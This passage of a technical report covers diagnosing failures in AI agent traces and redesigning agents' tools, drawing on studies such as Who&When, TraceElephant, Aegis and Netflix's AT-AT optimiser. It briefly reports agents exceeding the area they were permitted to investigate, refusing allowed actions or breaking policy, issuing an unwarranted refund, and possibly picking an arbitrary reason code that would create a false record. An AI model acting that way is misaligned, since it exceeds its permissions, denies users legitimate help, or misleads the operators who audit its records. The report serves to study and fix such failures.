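Analysts can also search the text directly with SQL, a language for querying databases. A query can count how often an error message appears or list the runs in which a certain call followed it. When the wording is fixed, as in most error messages, a text pattern is more exact than an embedding and takes almost no computing power. *Taxi* compares these methods with two kinds of model that classify steps by their meaning.

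| Method | Cost per step | Steps it can classify | If the categories change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and clustering | Low, paid once | All | Cheap to update |
| Text patterns | None | Only those that match a pattern | Cheap to update |
| Decision model, which picks among fixed answers | Medium | All | The model has to run again |
| Language model that writes text | High | All | The model has to run again |

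Support for decision models was still experimental.

Grouping steps can reveal faults that no single trace makes obvious. Users found the broken search tool because a large group of steps had all found nothing. Other groups revealed an expired credential, a program missing from the agents' environment, and thousands of lookups of a fact that never changed. Another contained runs in which agents had gone beyond the area they had permission to investigate. These are anecdotes from the system's users, so they don't show how many faults the system misses.

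Analysts also looked at the code-review runs that had reached the 20-step limit. These runs contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where a piece of code was defined. *Taxi* concludes that the lookup tool needed fixing, not the model. That is plausible, but only a test with a better tool could confirm it.

Once a team understands a fault, it can write a check that looks for it in all new runs. *Taxi* calls such a check an evaluator. One for the refund agent might require every run that issues a refund to look up the refund policy:

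```
name: refund-policy-lookup
project: refund-assistant
description: Refund runs must look up the policy.
failure_examples:
  - run-0412
filter_sql: |
  SELECT DISTINCT trajectory_id AS id
  FROM project_steps
  WHERE tool_calls::text ~* 'refund_order'
success_sql: |
  SELECT DISTINCT trajectory_id AS id
  FROM project_steps
  WHERE tool_calls::text ~* 'get_refund_policy'
```

The first query selects the runs that called the refund tool, and the second selects those that looked up the policy. The check passes only if every run from the first query also appears in the second. Before applying the check to new runs, the system tests it on `run-0412`, which has the known fault, and reports an error in the check if that run doesn't fail. If no run issued a refund, the system reports that it skipped the check, so nobody mistakes an absence of refunds for good behaviour. The check would still pass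 a run that looked up the policy after the refund. To catch that, a stricter version would have to compare the order of the steps.

Docent, an open-source tool from 2025, uses language models to look for problems in the traces. *Taxi* argues that having a model read every trace costs too much and takes too long at production volumes. However, *Taxi* competes with Docent and doesn't test which approach finds more faults.

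*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of having the model DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnose 275 traces, once in full and once condensed to one line per step. The full traces cost $16.45 and the condensed ones $1.91, with similar accuracy. At those prices, a million traces would cost about $60,000 in full or $7,000 condensed. A team with a few thousand runs a month could easily afford to have a model read them all.

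Clustering takes less compute than having a model read whole runs, but it is unlikely to find a fault that leaves a step looking normal. The mistaken kettle refund would be grouped with thousands of correct refunds, because the call is worded normally. A model that reads the whole run can compare the order with the customer's message. A sensible compromise is to use clusters and queries to choose suspicious runs, add a random sample of the others, and have a model or a person read all of these in full.

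### Locating the decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying the step or component where a failure began. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

They define the decisive error by asking what would have happened if one action had been different. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ*′ be the run that results from replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one and adjusting the later steps to match. Step *t* is decisive if

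*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. In the refund task, the run would have succeeded if the agent had chosen order 1042 instead of 1047, so the choice of 1047 is decisive.

Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the failures, and were initially unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. The researchers then gave models the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in halves to narrow down where the failure occurred. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

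Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained what each agent wrote but not the full input it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures from such logs. They built a dataset, TraceElephant, of 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes the inputs, tool logs and metadata such as each agent's configuration. An agent that could look up parts of the trace got the following results.

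| What the trace included | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of 76% in step accuracy is relative; full traces added about 13 percentage points. Letting the agent rerun parts of the task to test its suspicions added another 3 points, bringing accuracy to 33.3%. These figures are for an agent that also knows the task's correct answer. Without that answer, accuracy with full traces fell to 26.1%, which is probably closer to what a team can expect from production runs.

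Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The method found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Bad plans often cause no visible trouble until much later, while late failures tend to leave clear contradictions in nearby steps.

AgentRx gives the model more help by first checking the run against a set of rules. It generates these rules from the tools' parameter definitions, any policy documents and the run itself. Each rule specifies when it applies and how to test whether a step complies. For example, after an agent says that a shop has 11 T-shirt options available, a rule can check that count against the tool's response. The system logs each violation with its evidence, and an LLM judge uses the log to choose the decisive step. Barke and colleagues report that this improved step accuracy by 75% on average relative to earlier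 methods. A maintainer can also use the log to check the evidence for a diagnosis without rereading the whole trace.

The three studies look for slightly different steps. Suppose the refund system has a separate component that compares the chosen order with the customer's message, and it misses the mismatch. Under the Who&When definition, the wrong choice is still the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker failed. Barke and colleagues also look for the first failure from which the run doesn't recover, and they describe a case in which this led them to a later step than the one in Who&When. If the wrong choice is blamed, a maintainer might make the order list clearer; if the checker is blamed, they might repair the check. Both changes could be worthwhile. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in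 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions recent work that accepts several defensible attributions for one failure.

The best method that Chen and colleagues tested missed about two thirds of the decisive steps, even with full traces and the chance to rerun parts of the task. The models they compared dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A maintainer can use an automated attribution to decide where to start reading, but shouldn't rewrite a tool on that evidence alone.

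### Faults in the running system

A tool with a good description and correct code can still fail because a server is slow or a connection breaks. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise such faults. They ran five multi-agent applications and introduced ten kinds of fault, such as unavailable tools, 15-second delays, corrupted results and calls sent to the wrong tool. This produced 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones.

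The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the correct fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the affected component in 31% of the cases that had one, and got both right in 22%.

Explicit errors were much easier to diagnose than silent ones. The model included the correct fault among its three best guesses for 24 of 25 failed tools, but for only 11 of 25 slow tools, 4 of 25 corrupted results and 1 of 25 bypassed safety checks. The result for slow tools is odd, because the trace shows the 15-second delay. A simple rule that compares each call's duration with the tool's usual duration would probably catch most slow calls. The researchers left rule-based detection for later work, so their results don't show that the telemetry is inadequate.

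Some models also received a normal run of the same task for comparison. With it, Qwen3-14B included the right fault among its three guesses 35 percentage points more often for slow tools and 55 points more often for oversized responses that had flooded the agent's input. The normal run did not help with bypassed safety checks, and it slightly worsened recognition of corrupted results. Production systems rarely have a successful run of the identical task, but maintainers can keep recent successful runs of similar tasks for comparison.

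Corrupted results matter most to a tool maintainer because they can look plausible. The maintainer can't detect them from the trace alone and has to call the tool again with the same arguments and compare the result with the underlying data.

### Tool, agent, task or infrastructure

A maintainer who knows where a run went wrong still has to work out what to change. In *Aegis*, Song and colleagues studied failures in how agents interact with their surroundings, including their tools. They analysed 142 failed runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on airline, retail, file, sales and medical tasks. For each run, they found the first subtask that failed and assigned that failure to one of six categories.

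| Failure | Example from the tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't find all the information it needs | It reads only part of a patient's history |
| The agent is wrong about its current state | It runs a file command in the wrong folder |
| The agent mishandles a tool's output | It has all the times it needs but miscalculates their average |
| The agent breaks a rule or refuses something allowed | It changes a flight that the airline's policy does not allow it to change |
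| The agent ignores a user's instruction | It fills a new file with its own text instead of the user's |
| The agent runs out of steps or tokens | It receives over 200 customer cases in one result |

These categories describe what happened, not who was responsible. Barke and colleagues would count the wrong average as the agent misinterpreting output, while Song and colleagues treat it as a failure that a better tool could prevent by calculating the average itself.

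They tested the model's part in such mistakes by giving it only the data for the operation that had failed, such as the list of times. The model then consistently got it right. They conclude that the other text in the agent's input had distracted it. The test shows that the model could do the calculation, but not which text distracted it. It could have been the tool's long result, the system prompt or the conversation. A maintainer would have to shorten the result and rerun the task to find out.

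Changing one thing at a time is the most reliable way to separate the possible causes.

| Suspected cause | Evidence in the records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Different models fail at the same call | Change only the tool and rerun the tasks |
| Agent | One model or prompt fails where others succeed | Keep the tool and change the model or prompt |
| Task | All agents fail, and the request or expected answer is doubtful | Have a person attempt the task with the same tools |
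| Infrastructure | Failures begin together or affect one server | Repeat the same call later with the same arguments |

When several models make the same mistakes, the cause may be the tools they share or the task itself. In the code-review runs, all four models used the same tools and misjudged the same 574 of 2,737 warnings. About 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 574, 265 came from a single repository, where the code looked dangerous but was mostly labeled safe in the dataset. *Taxi* suggests that the labels may be wrong or may exclude older flaws. In that case, the task was at fault, and changing the tools to match the labels would have made them worse.

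A failure can also have two causes. An expired credential is an infrastructure problem, but if the tool reports only "request failed", its error message is a separate fault. Renewing the credential fixes today's runs, and a clearer message would help agents stop sooner the next time it expires.

### A patient record with missing pages

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for a patient's lowest blood pressure reading. The agent finds the patient, calls a records tool, receives ten readings and reports the lowest. But the database contains 34 readings, and one of the others is lower, so the answer is wrong even though every call succeeded. Song and colleagues found this type of fault in their medical tasks, where a tool returned partial records by default and agents often didn't realise it.

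The analyst can rule out the infrastructure as the cause by repeating the call. It returns the same ten readings, and the tool's code shows that this limit is deliberate. The task is also sound, because the request is clear and a person could get all 34 readings by asking for the remaining pages.

To check the agent, the analyst gives the model all 34 readings and nothing else, and it picks the right one. The analyst then checks what the agent had read during the original run. Neither the tool's description nor its result indicates that there are more readings than the tool returned. If the result had included "10 of 34 readings" and the agent had stopped there, the agent would be the most likely cause of the failure.

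Failures to find all the necessary information accounted for most of the other models' failures in the medical tasks: 91% for GPT-4.1, 100% for GPT-4.1 mini and 90% for o3. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, although all three come from OpenAI and may share some tendencies.

The last test is to change the tool. Song and colleagues made their medical tool report the total number of records and how many the agent had retrieved. Across 30 tasks, GPT-4.1's failures of this type fell from ten to none.

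The tool's implementation was at fault because it returned a partial result that looked complete. The agent contributed to the mistake, since a more cautious one might have asked for another page anyway. But the provider can fix the tool once, and the fix will apply to every agent that calls it.

After the repair, agents retrieved more data, and four of the 30 tasks failed because the agents ran out of steps or tokens, which had not happened before. Total failures still fell from 11 to 5, but the cost of running the medical tasks rose by 29 to 33%, depending on the model.

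## Redesigning a tool by hand

Once a maintainer has traced a failure to a tool, they can reword its description, which can't break the tool's code, or change its implementation. They can also merge, split or remove tools. Each kind of change suits a different kind of mistake, so the maintainer can use the records to choose between them.

### Names and descriptions

A tool's description needs work when agents choose the wrong tool, overlook the right one, or supply valid but unhelpful arguments. Claude, for example, kept adding "2025" to its searches. These searches still returned results, so the problem was visible in the text of the queries but not in an error count. Anthropic was right to fix this in the description rather than delete the year in code, because some users do want results from 2025, and only the model has access to their request. Anthropic published neither the new wording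 nor figures for its effect, but a sentence such as "Add a year only if the user asks about a particular period" would address the problem.

Anthropic advises describing a tool as if to a new colleague, spelling out what the team takes for granted, such as special query formats and internal terms. Names can help too. Calling two search tools `asana_search` and `jira_search` shows which service each one covers.

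The most useful additions respond to mistakes in the traces. Ravichandran and colleagues give examples from Netflix's internal tools. Their automatic optimiser, AT-AT, wrote them, but a person who had read the same traces could have done so too. One addition warns agents not to guess the name of a section of the company's information from the name of a product or team. Another explains that a tool searches stored documents and code, not live metrics or logs, and advises against repeating almost the same search after it finds nothing.

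### Parameters

Invalid values are the obvious sign of a badly described parameter, but agents can also supply valid values that return far more data than they need. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, give the example of a tool that fetches past stock prices. Its description lists a `period` parameter and mentions that the caller can use "start and end" instead, but doesn't give the exact names of those parameters or a date format. When a user asks what happened around last March, the agent uses `period` and fetches several years of prices. No call fails, but the results are large, and the answers are slow and expensive.

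A revised version of the tool names the parameters `start_date` and `end_date` and specifies the format yyyy-mm-dd. The agent can then request only the dates it needs. Hasan and colleagues give this as an example and don't measure the saving.

Anthropic similarly recommends replacing a parameter called `user` with `user_id`, and having the code enforce the expected type. The refund tool's ambiguous `id` could become `order_id`. Renaming a parameter can break other software that calls the tool, so AT-AT had to leave the names and parameters of existing tools unchanged. A human maintainer can add the new name and keep accepting the old one until nobody uses it.

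Sometimes it is easier to make the code more tolerant, which needs no extra text in the tool's description. AT-AT changed a telecom tool so that it would find a customer whether or not the phone number contained the usual punctuation.

### How common poor descriptions are

Hasan and colleagues collected the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. They identified six things that a good description should have, and three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on each of the six. An average below 3 counted as a defect.

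| What the models looked for | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|
| A clear purpose | 56.0% |
| When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Its limitations | 89.8% |
| The meaning of its parameters | 84.3% |
| Enough length and detail | 79.1% |
| Useful examples | 77.9% |

97.1% of the tools had at least one defect. Servers run by companies such as PayPal and GitHub did not score significantly better than those from the wider community. The description of PayPal's tool for creating invoices was only four words long: "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

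The 97.1% figure reflects a demanding checklist, so it is not the share of tools that cause agents to fail. A description that explained everything but gave no example could count as defective, even if the tool was too simple to need one. An average score just under 3 also counted as a defect, so an Airbnb search tool that scored 3, 2 and 3 for its purpose was marked unclear.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied a much larger set of 10,831 servers. They had a language model compare the descriptions with the tools' code, so they could find false statements as well as omissions. These were among the most common problems:

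| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| A tool name that other tools also use | 7,894 |
| An unclear account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| A wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant details | 2,904 |

The repeated names, which affect about 73% of the collection, are often generic, such as `read_file`. They cause problems only when an agent connects to two servers that use the same name. Descriptions that give the wrong meaning for a parameter are more worrying, because an agent that follows them carefully will still call the tool incorrectly.

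The two studies give very different rates for similar problems. Hasan and colleagues found deficient guidance on when to use the tool in 89% of the tools they studied, while Wang, Li and colleagues found it missing in 2,972 cases, about 27% of their total. The first study marked down weak guidance, while the second counted missing and confusing guidance separately. Both used language models as graders. Both found that poor descriptions are common, but neither provides a rate that a maintainer could apply to tools in general.

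Wang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the quality of a description affects which tool a model selects. They gave GPT-4o mini a set of tools that worked identically but had different descriptions, with random identifiers as names. Clearly describing what a tool does and when to use it raised its selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy added 8.8 percentage points, and completeness added 5.9. A tool whose description met their whole standard was chosen over equivalent tools 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

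A higher selection rate doesn't prove that a tool is better. Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, found that some edits to a description can drastically increase how often models choose a tool over its competitors. An edit can therefore increase calls to a tool without helping the agent complete the task, which is what matters to the user.

### What fuller descriptions gain and cost

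Hasan and colleagues measured task completion directly. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions of the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks in six domains, including finance, web search and navigation. They ran the tools themselves to find real examples and limitations. A request for stock prices with the same start and end date, for example, returned nothing, a limitation worth adding to the description. Four models then attempted the tasks.

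| Model | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and domain and fell in four.

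These regressions are less alarming than they look. Judging by the percentages, three of the four are a difference of one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 web search tasks, down from 15. But the web search tests with the new descriptions also used a different search server, so the descriptions may not have caused the drop.

The increase in steps is also less certain than it looks from the headline figure. For the first three models, the "before" figures come from an earlier study. Hasan and colleagues ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions, and its average number of steps fell. That model also received shorter descriptions, without examples or explanations of parameters, because it had less room for input. Yet in the paper's breakdown, 74% of Qwen3-Next's tasks took more steps. The gain in success is better supported because it appears in the one comparison made under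 the same conditions, where it is statistically significant.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that richer descriptions lead agents to explore more, and that this extra work sometimes brings them closer to a solution they still don't reach. In one map task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps with richer descriptions instead of 9. It passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8, but still failed the task.

Longer tool descriptions cost money even when agents behave as before, because every model call normally includes all of them. If an agent has 30 tools and a maintainer adds 150 tokens to each description, every model call has 4,500 more input tokens, and a run with ten calls processes 45,000 more. If the new text also leads the agent to make 17 calls instead of ten, the added text alone accounts for 76,500 tokens. Model companies often charge less for repeated input, but it takes up just as much of the context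 window.

Space can be the more serious limit. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's intermediate reasoning and the tools' results must all fit in the model's limited input. In developer discussions collected for *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), users complained of prompts of about 11,700 tokens, of which MCP instructions took up 40%, or nearly 4,700 tokens, before the agent had done anything. Some also reported that tools failed because their descriptions were too long.

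Extra text can also be confusing. The rewritten description of the stock-price tool included a helpful instruction to set the end date one day later than expected. It also included a vague warning about a "contradiction" in the data that the agent was supposed to resolve. Hasan and colleagues tried leaving out parts of the descriptions and got these success rates with GPT-4.1:

| Parts included | Finance | Navigation |
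|---|---|---|
| All | 57.5% | 31.0% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Purpose and usage guidance | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% |

The short version with usage guidance was best for finance, but the full version was best for navigation. Each domain had about 40 tasks, so a difference of ten points is four or five tasks, and the exact ranking could easily change in another run. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference across the five combinations tested, but the tests were too small to rule out a moderate one.

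A sensible approach is to start a tool's description with a clear statement of its purpose and add a sentence only when it would prevent a mistake found in the traces. An agent's owner can do this even for somebody else's tools. Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaces a server's tool descriptions before the model reads them, so the owner can adapt the wording to a particular model without access to the server's code.

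### The content and length of results

A tool's results need trimming when they contain fields that never influence a later step. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that reads conversations in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The detailed result takes 206 tokens, while the concise one takes 72 because it leaves out the identifiers for the thread, the channel and the user. But an agent needs the thread's identifier to fetch replies, so with only the concise result it can read the message but not the replies.

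Anthropic's solution is a parameter that lets the agent choose between "concise" and "detailed" results. Suppose an agent always requests the concise result first and needs a second call for the identifiers in a share *q* of cases. It then uses an average of 72 + 206*q* tokens, compared with 206 if it always requests the detailed result. Starting with the concise result therefore uses fewer tokens if *q* is below about 65%. The true threshold is lower, because a second tool call usually requires another model call, which processes the whole conversation again. A maintainer can estimate *q* from the traces by counting how often a later call uses one of the identifiers.

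Many systems label records with long random strings, which a model has to copy exactly. Anthropic found that replacing these strings with meaningful names, or just with numbers counting up from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks, but it gives no figures. In the refund task, "lamp, order 1042" and "kettle, order 1047" are easier to match to the customer's request than two random strings.

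Readable names may not be unique. If two customers are called Jane Smith, a tool that issues refunds needs a more exact identifier. Short numbers avoid this problem, but the server has to keep a list of what each number refers to. Since any copy of an MCP server may now answer a request, the copies would need to share that list.

Anthropic recommends filters, pagination and a maximum length for results that are still too long. Claude Code, its coding agent, limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. A shortened result should indicate that something is missing and how to get it, for example by running a narrower search. The medical records tool caused wrong answers because its results didn't indicate that anything was missing.

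### Error messages

An agent that repeats a failed call unchanged, or gives up on a task it could have finished, may have received an error message that didn't help. Anthropic advises replacing bare codes and listings of internal program steps with specific instructions. For a refund call that lacks a reason code, the two kinds of message might look like this:

```
Unhelpful:  Error 422: unprocessable request

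Helpful:    refund_reason_code is missing. Use "damaged", "late"
            or "unwanted". If the customer has not given a reason,
            ask before calling this tool again.
```

Without the last sentence of the helpful message, an agent could pick any of the three codes just to make the call succeed, which would turn a visible error into a false record.

Advice on recovery can go in the description instead, but there it uses tokens in every model call, while an error message uses them only when something has gone wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example from a coding agent's file-editing tool, which fails if the text to be replaced isn't in the file. AT-AT added advice to the description telling the agent to read the file again and copy the text exactly, including spaces and line endings. In the error message, the same advice would reach the agent when it needed it, but too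 late to prevent the first failure, so a very common mistake may justify a sentence in both places.

A tool should also distinguish between finding nothing and being unable to search. The Netflix descriptions include a warning that a search of a chat channel may come back empty because the agent lacks access to the channel. A better implementation would return a separate message for that case. The agent could then report the access problem to the user instead of concluding that nobody had discussed the topic.

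### Computing in code what agents get wrong

If agents have the right data but keep miscalculating, the tool can do the calculation for them. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a test task in which a customer demands a full refund for a flight. The customer claims to have booked it 10 hours ago, which would be within the airline's 24-hour limit, but the booking is 13 days old.

They compared two runs of the task with the same agent but different versions of the tools. In both runs, the agent looked up the reservation with the same tool and had the current time in its instructions.

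| Step | Original result | Revised result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns | The booking date, 2 May 2024 | The booking date, the current date (15 May 2024), 320.95 hours since booking, and a flag: within 24 hours = false |
| The agent concludes | The customer booked about 10 hours ago | The customer booked about 13 days ago, not 10 hours ago |
| The agent acts | It cancels the reservation and refunds the customer | It refuses the refund |

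The first agent had all the information it needed. From 2 May to 15 May is 13 days, or 312 hours, which is far more than 24. But the agent had to realise that the claim needed checking, find the current date in its instructions and subtract one date from the other. It repeated the customer's figure instead. With the revised tool, the code had already done the subtraction:

```
hours_since_booking = (current_time - booking_time) in hours   # 320.95
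within_24h = hours_since_booking <= 24                         # false
```

The result now contradicted the customer's claim directly, and the agent used it to reject the claim.

This is one pair of runs, chosen as an illustration. The two sets of tools also differed in some descriptions, including the cancellation tool's, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the new fields. Still, the second agent's reply mentions the booking's age, which suggests that the fields caused the difference.

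Adding the flag also puts part of the airline's policy into the tool. If the limit changes to 48 hours, someone has to update the code, and an agent that relies on an outdated flag will make wrong decisions. Returning the elapsed hours alongside the flag makes such an error easier to notice. The flag covers only one rule, so if the airline refunds older bookings for other reasons, such as a cancelled flight, the agent still has to check for those separately.

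An agent could also ignore the flag. In a stricter design, the cancellation tool would check the booking's age itself and reject refunds that the policy doesn't allow. That would stop a wrongful refund even if the agent accepted the customer's claim, but staff would need another way to approve exceptions.

Calculations are worth moving into code when they have one correct answer and the tool has the necessary data, as with elapsed time, totals and remaining allowances. Deciding whether a sightseeing tour counts as a conference activity is unsuitable for code because the answer depends on the circumstances, and a flag would present a guess as fact.

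Sometimes a bug in a tool looks like an agent's mistake. In a set of shopping tools, AT-AT found that the tool for changing an order did not correctly apply the replacement item's price and options, a bug that rewording the tool's description could not have fixed.

### Merging and splitting tools

When many traces contain the same sequence of calls, a single tool may be able to replace it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that lists users, lists their events and then creates a new event. A `schedule_event` tool could find a free time and make the booking. The agent would then make one call instead of three and wouldn't have to read the intermediate lists.

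Merging can also remove a step where agents make mistakes. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' telecom tasks, a customer has run out of mobile data. The original lookup tool takes the customer's phone number and returns three phone lines without indicating which one has that number. In one run, the agent checked the first line and overlooked that its number differed from the customer's by one digit. Because that line had used only 3.2 of its 5 GB, the agent concluded that data usage was not the problem. The line with the customer's number had used 15.1 of its 15 GB.

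AT-AT added a tool that finds a line directly from its phone number. The agent then found the right line in all 5 trials, whereas it had stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30 trials without the tool. These samples are too small to prove much, since an agent that still had a 7 in 30 chance of stopping at the wrong line would avoid that error in all five trials about 26% of the time. The stronger argument for the tool is that the agent no longer has to choose between lines, so it has no opportunity to choose the wrong one.

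A merged tool can also guarantee the order of its steps. In the appointment example from *Agent System Operations*, the agent cancels a patient's appointment and then finds that no other slot is free. A `reschedule_appointment` tool could reserve a new slot and cancel the old one only if the reservation succeeds.

However, a merged tool gives the agent less control. Anthropic suggests a `get_customer_context` tool that gathers a customer's details, transactions and notes in one call, but an agent that needs only an email address would have to read everything the tool returns. Merging also leaves fewer separate steps for a person to inspect or approve.

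Splitting a tool makes sense when it does several jobs and agents confuse them. The evidence would be calls that mix parameters meant for different jobs, or that trigger an action when the user only asked a question. For example, if a refund tool both calculates and pays the refund, an agent might pay a customer who only wanted to know the amount. Separate tools for calculating and paying refunds would make that mistake less likely and let the operator give some agents access only to the calculation tool.

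### Removing tools

Anthropic warns that too many tools, or overlapping tools, can distract agents from efficient strategies. Some tools should be removed because they suit ordinary software better than a language model. For example, a program can search a whole address book with almost no computation, but an agent with a `list_contacts` tool has to read every entry. Anthropic suggests offering `search_contacts` instead.

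*Help or Hurdle?* (2025) found that giving six language models automatic access to MCP tools lowered their accuracy by an average of 9.5% on three types of task. It attributes this to friction between the information the tools retrieved and the models' own reasoning. Newer models may do better, and the result concerns access to tools in general, not the effect of removing one tool from a long list. Still, it is a reason to require evidence that a tool helps before keeping it.

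Low use is a reason to look more closely at a tool, but not enough reason to remove it, because the tool may be meant for a rare emergency. The maintainer should read the runs in which agents used it and check whether another tool could have done the same job. The maintainer should also look at runs in which agents gave up on one tool and switched to another, since that can be a sign that the two overlap.

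A provider that sees only the calls to its own tools can miss an overlap with another company's tools. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examines whether agents and tools from different developers will cooperate or hinder one another. The agent's operator sees all the calls and can disconnect tools that add nothing. Some harnesses also let the model search for tools when it needs them, which keeps most descriptions out of its input. These tools still need good descriptions so that the model can find them.

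Removing a tool can break software that depends on it. A cautious provider can first take the tool off the list that agents receive but leave its code running. If agents do as well on held-out tasks without the tool, and other software has stopped calling it, the provider can delete the code.

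## Automating the redesign

A program can read traces and edit tools in place of a maintainer. AT-AT, Netflix's optimiser, edits both tool descriptions and code after a single pass over old traces. Other optimisers edit only descriptions, or test each round of edits on the agent before starting the next. In tests, these systems have raised success on some tasks and left it unchanged or reduced it on others. They also often fail to predict which tasks their edits will break. In one experiment, the optimiser predicted about half of the tasks its edits fixed, but only a ninth of those they broke.

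### What AT-AT tries to maximise

Ravichandran and colleagues state AT-AT's aim as a formula. Let *D* stand for the tools' descriptions and *C* for their code. Pick an agent at random from those that use the tools, and a task *x* from those that users bring. The run produces a trace *τ*, and *r*(*τ*, *x*) is a score for how well the agent did the task. Then

best (*D*, *C*) = arg max E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)]

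where E is the average over agents, tasks and the random differences between runs, and "arg max" means the choice of *D* and *C* that makes this average as high as possible.

The average success rate can rise even when one agent's success rate falls. Suppose that 80% of runs come from one agent and 20% from another. If a change raises the first agent's success rate by 10 points and lowers the second's by 20, the average rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The change scores better under the formula, although it makes the tools much worse for the second agent's users.

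AT-AT never calculates this average. It edits the tools without running any agent on the new version, so its users have to check afterwards whether the average went up.

### From traces to edits

The optimiser is Pi, an open-source coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiments. Pi works in a folder that contains the tools' source code and a set of scored traces. The first message it receives includes the opening 4,000 characters of every failing trace and of up to three successful ones. An extract can end before the failure happens, but Pi can open the full trace in the folder.

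Pi is instructed to look for problems caused by the tools rather than by the agent's judgement. Signs of these include the agent choosing the wrong tool after an unclear description, a result that forces it to guess, and several calls for something that should take one. Pi should also read successful runs, so that a repair doesn't break what already works. It is also told that the tools will be used on held-out tasks, so its edits should fix general defects rather than one observed case.

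Pi may rewrite tool descriptions and, if the maintainer permits it, change the code. It can add information to a result, fix a bug or add a tool. It must keep every existing tool's name and parameters. The instructions also forbid it from writing task identifiers, specific inputs or expected answers into the tools.

An automatic check then confirms that the edited files still load or compile and that Pi has not added, deleted or changed any file outside the permitted ones. If the check fails, Pi resumes its session and tries again, up to five attempts in total.

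This check can't show that an edit is correct. A refund tool with the wrong time limit would pass, because its code still loads. The check also doesn't look for memorised answers, so the instructions are the only safeguard against them. Held-out tasks provide a proper test for both problems.

### Results on customer service tasks

The main test used τ²-bench-verified, a manually corrected benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, was the agent, and GPT-5.1 played the customers. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each training task five times to produce traces for the optimiser, then ran each held-out task 30 times with the original tools and 30 times with the new ones.

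| Domain | Success with original tools | Success with AT-AT's tools | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.17% | 59.17% | 0.23 |
| Retail | 77.00% | 74.67% | 0.23 |
| Telecom | 29.50% | 36.75% | 0.0033 |

The *p*-values come from a paired permutation test. Each is the probability of a difference at least this large if the new tools had no effect.

The gains in Airline and Telecom are almost equal, but only the Telecom gain is statistically significant. One reason is that Airline seems to have fewer held-out tasks. The reported percentages are consistent with 20 in Airline and 40 in Telecom. Repeating each task thirty times makes its result more precise but does not add tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Airline runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 17.5, so the new tools could have helped a lot or not at all.

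Ravichandran and colleagues compare these gains with the benchmark's public leaderboard, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64% in Airline and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, scored 72%. A redesign that added seven points would improve scores about as much as several months of model development, if the gain held up for other agents.

They also repeat a larger number, a 40% cut in task completion time that Anthropic reportedly achieved by redesigning an agent's tools. They attribute it to Anthropic's January 2025 post about a coding benchmark, but give no details of the tools, the tasks or the comparison. Without those details, the figure is weak evidence of what another redesign would achieve, and it measures how long tasks took rather than whether they succeeded.

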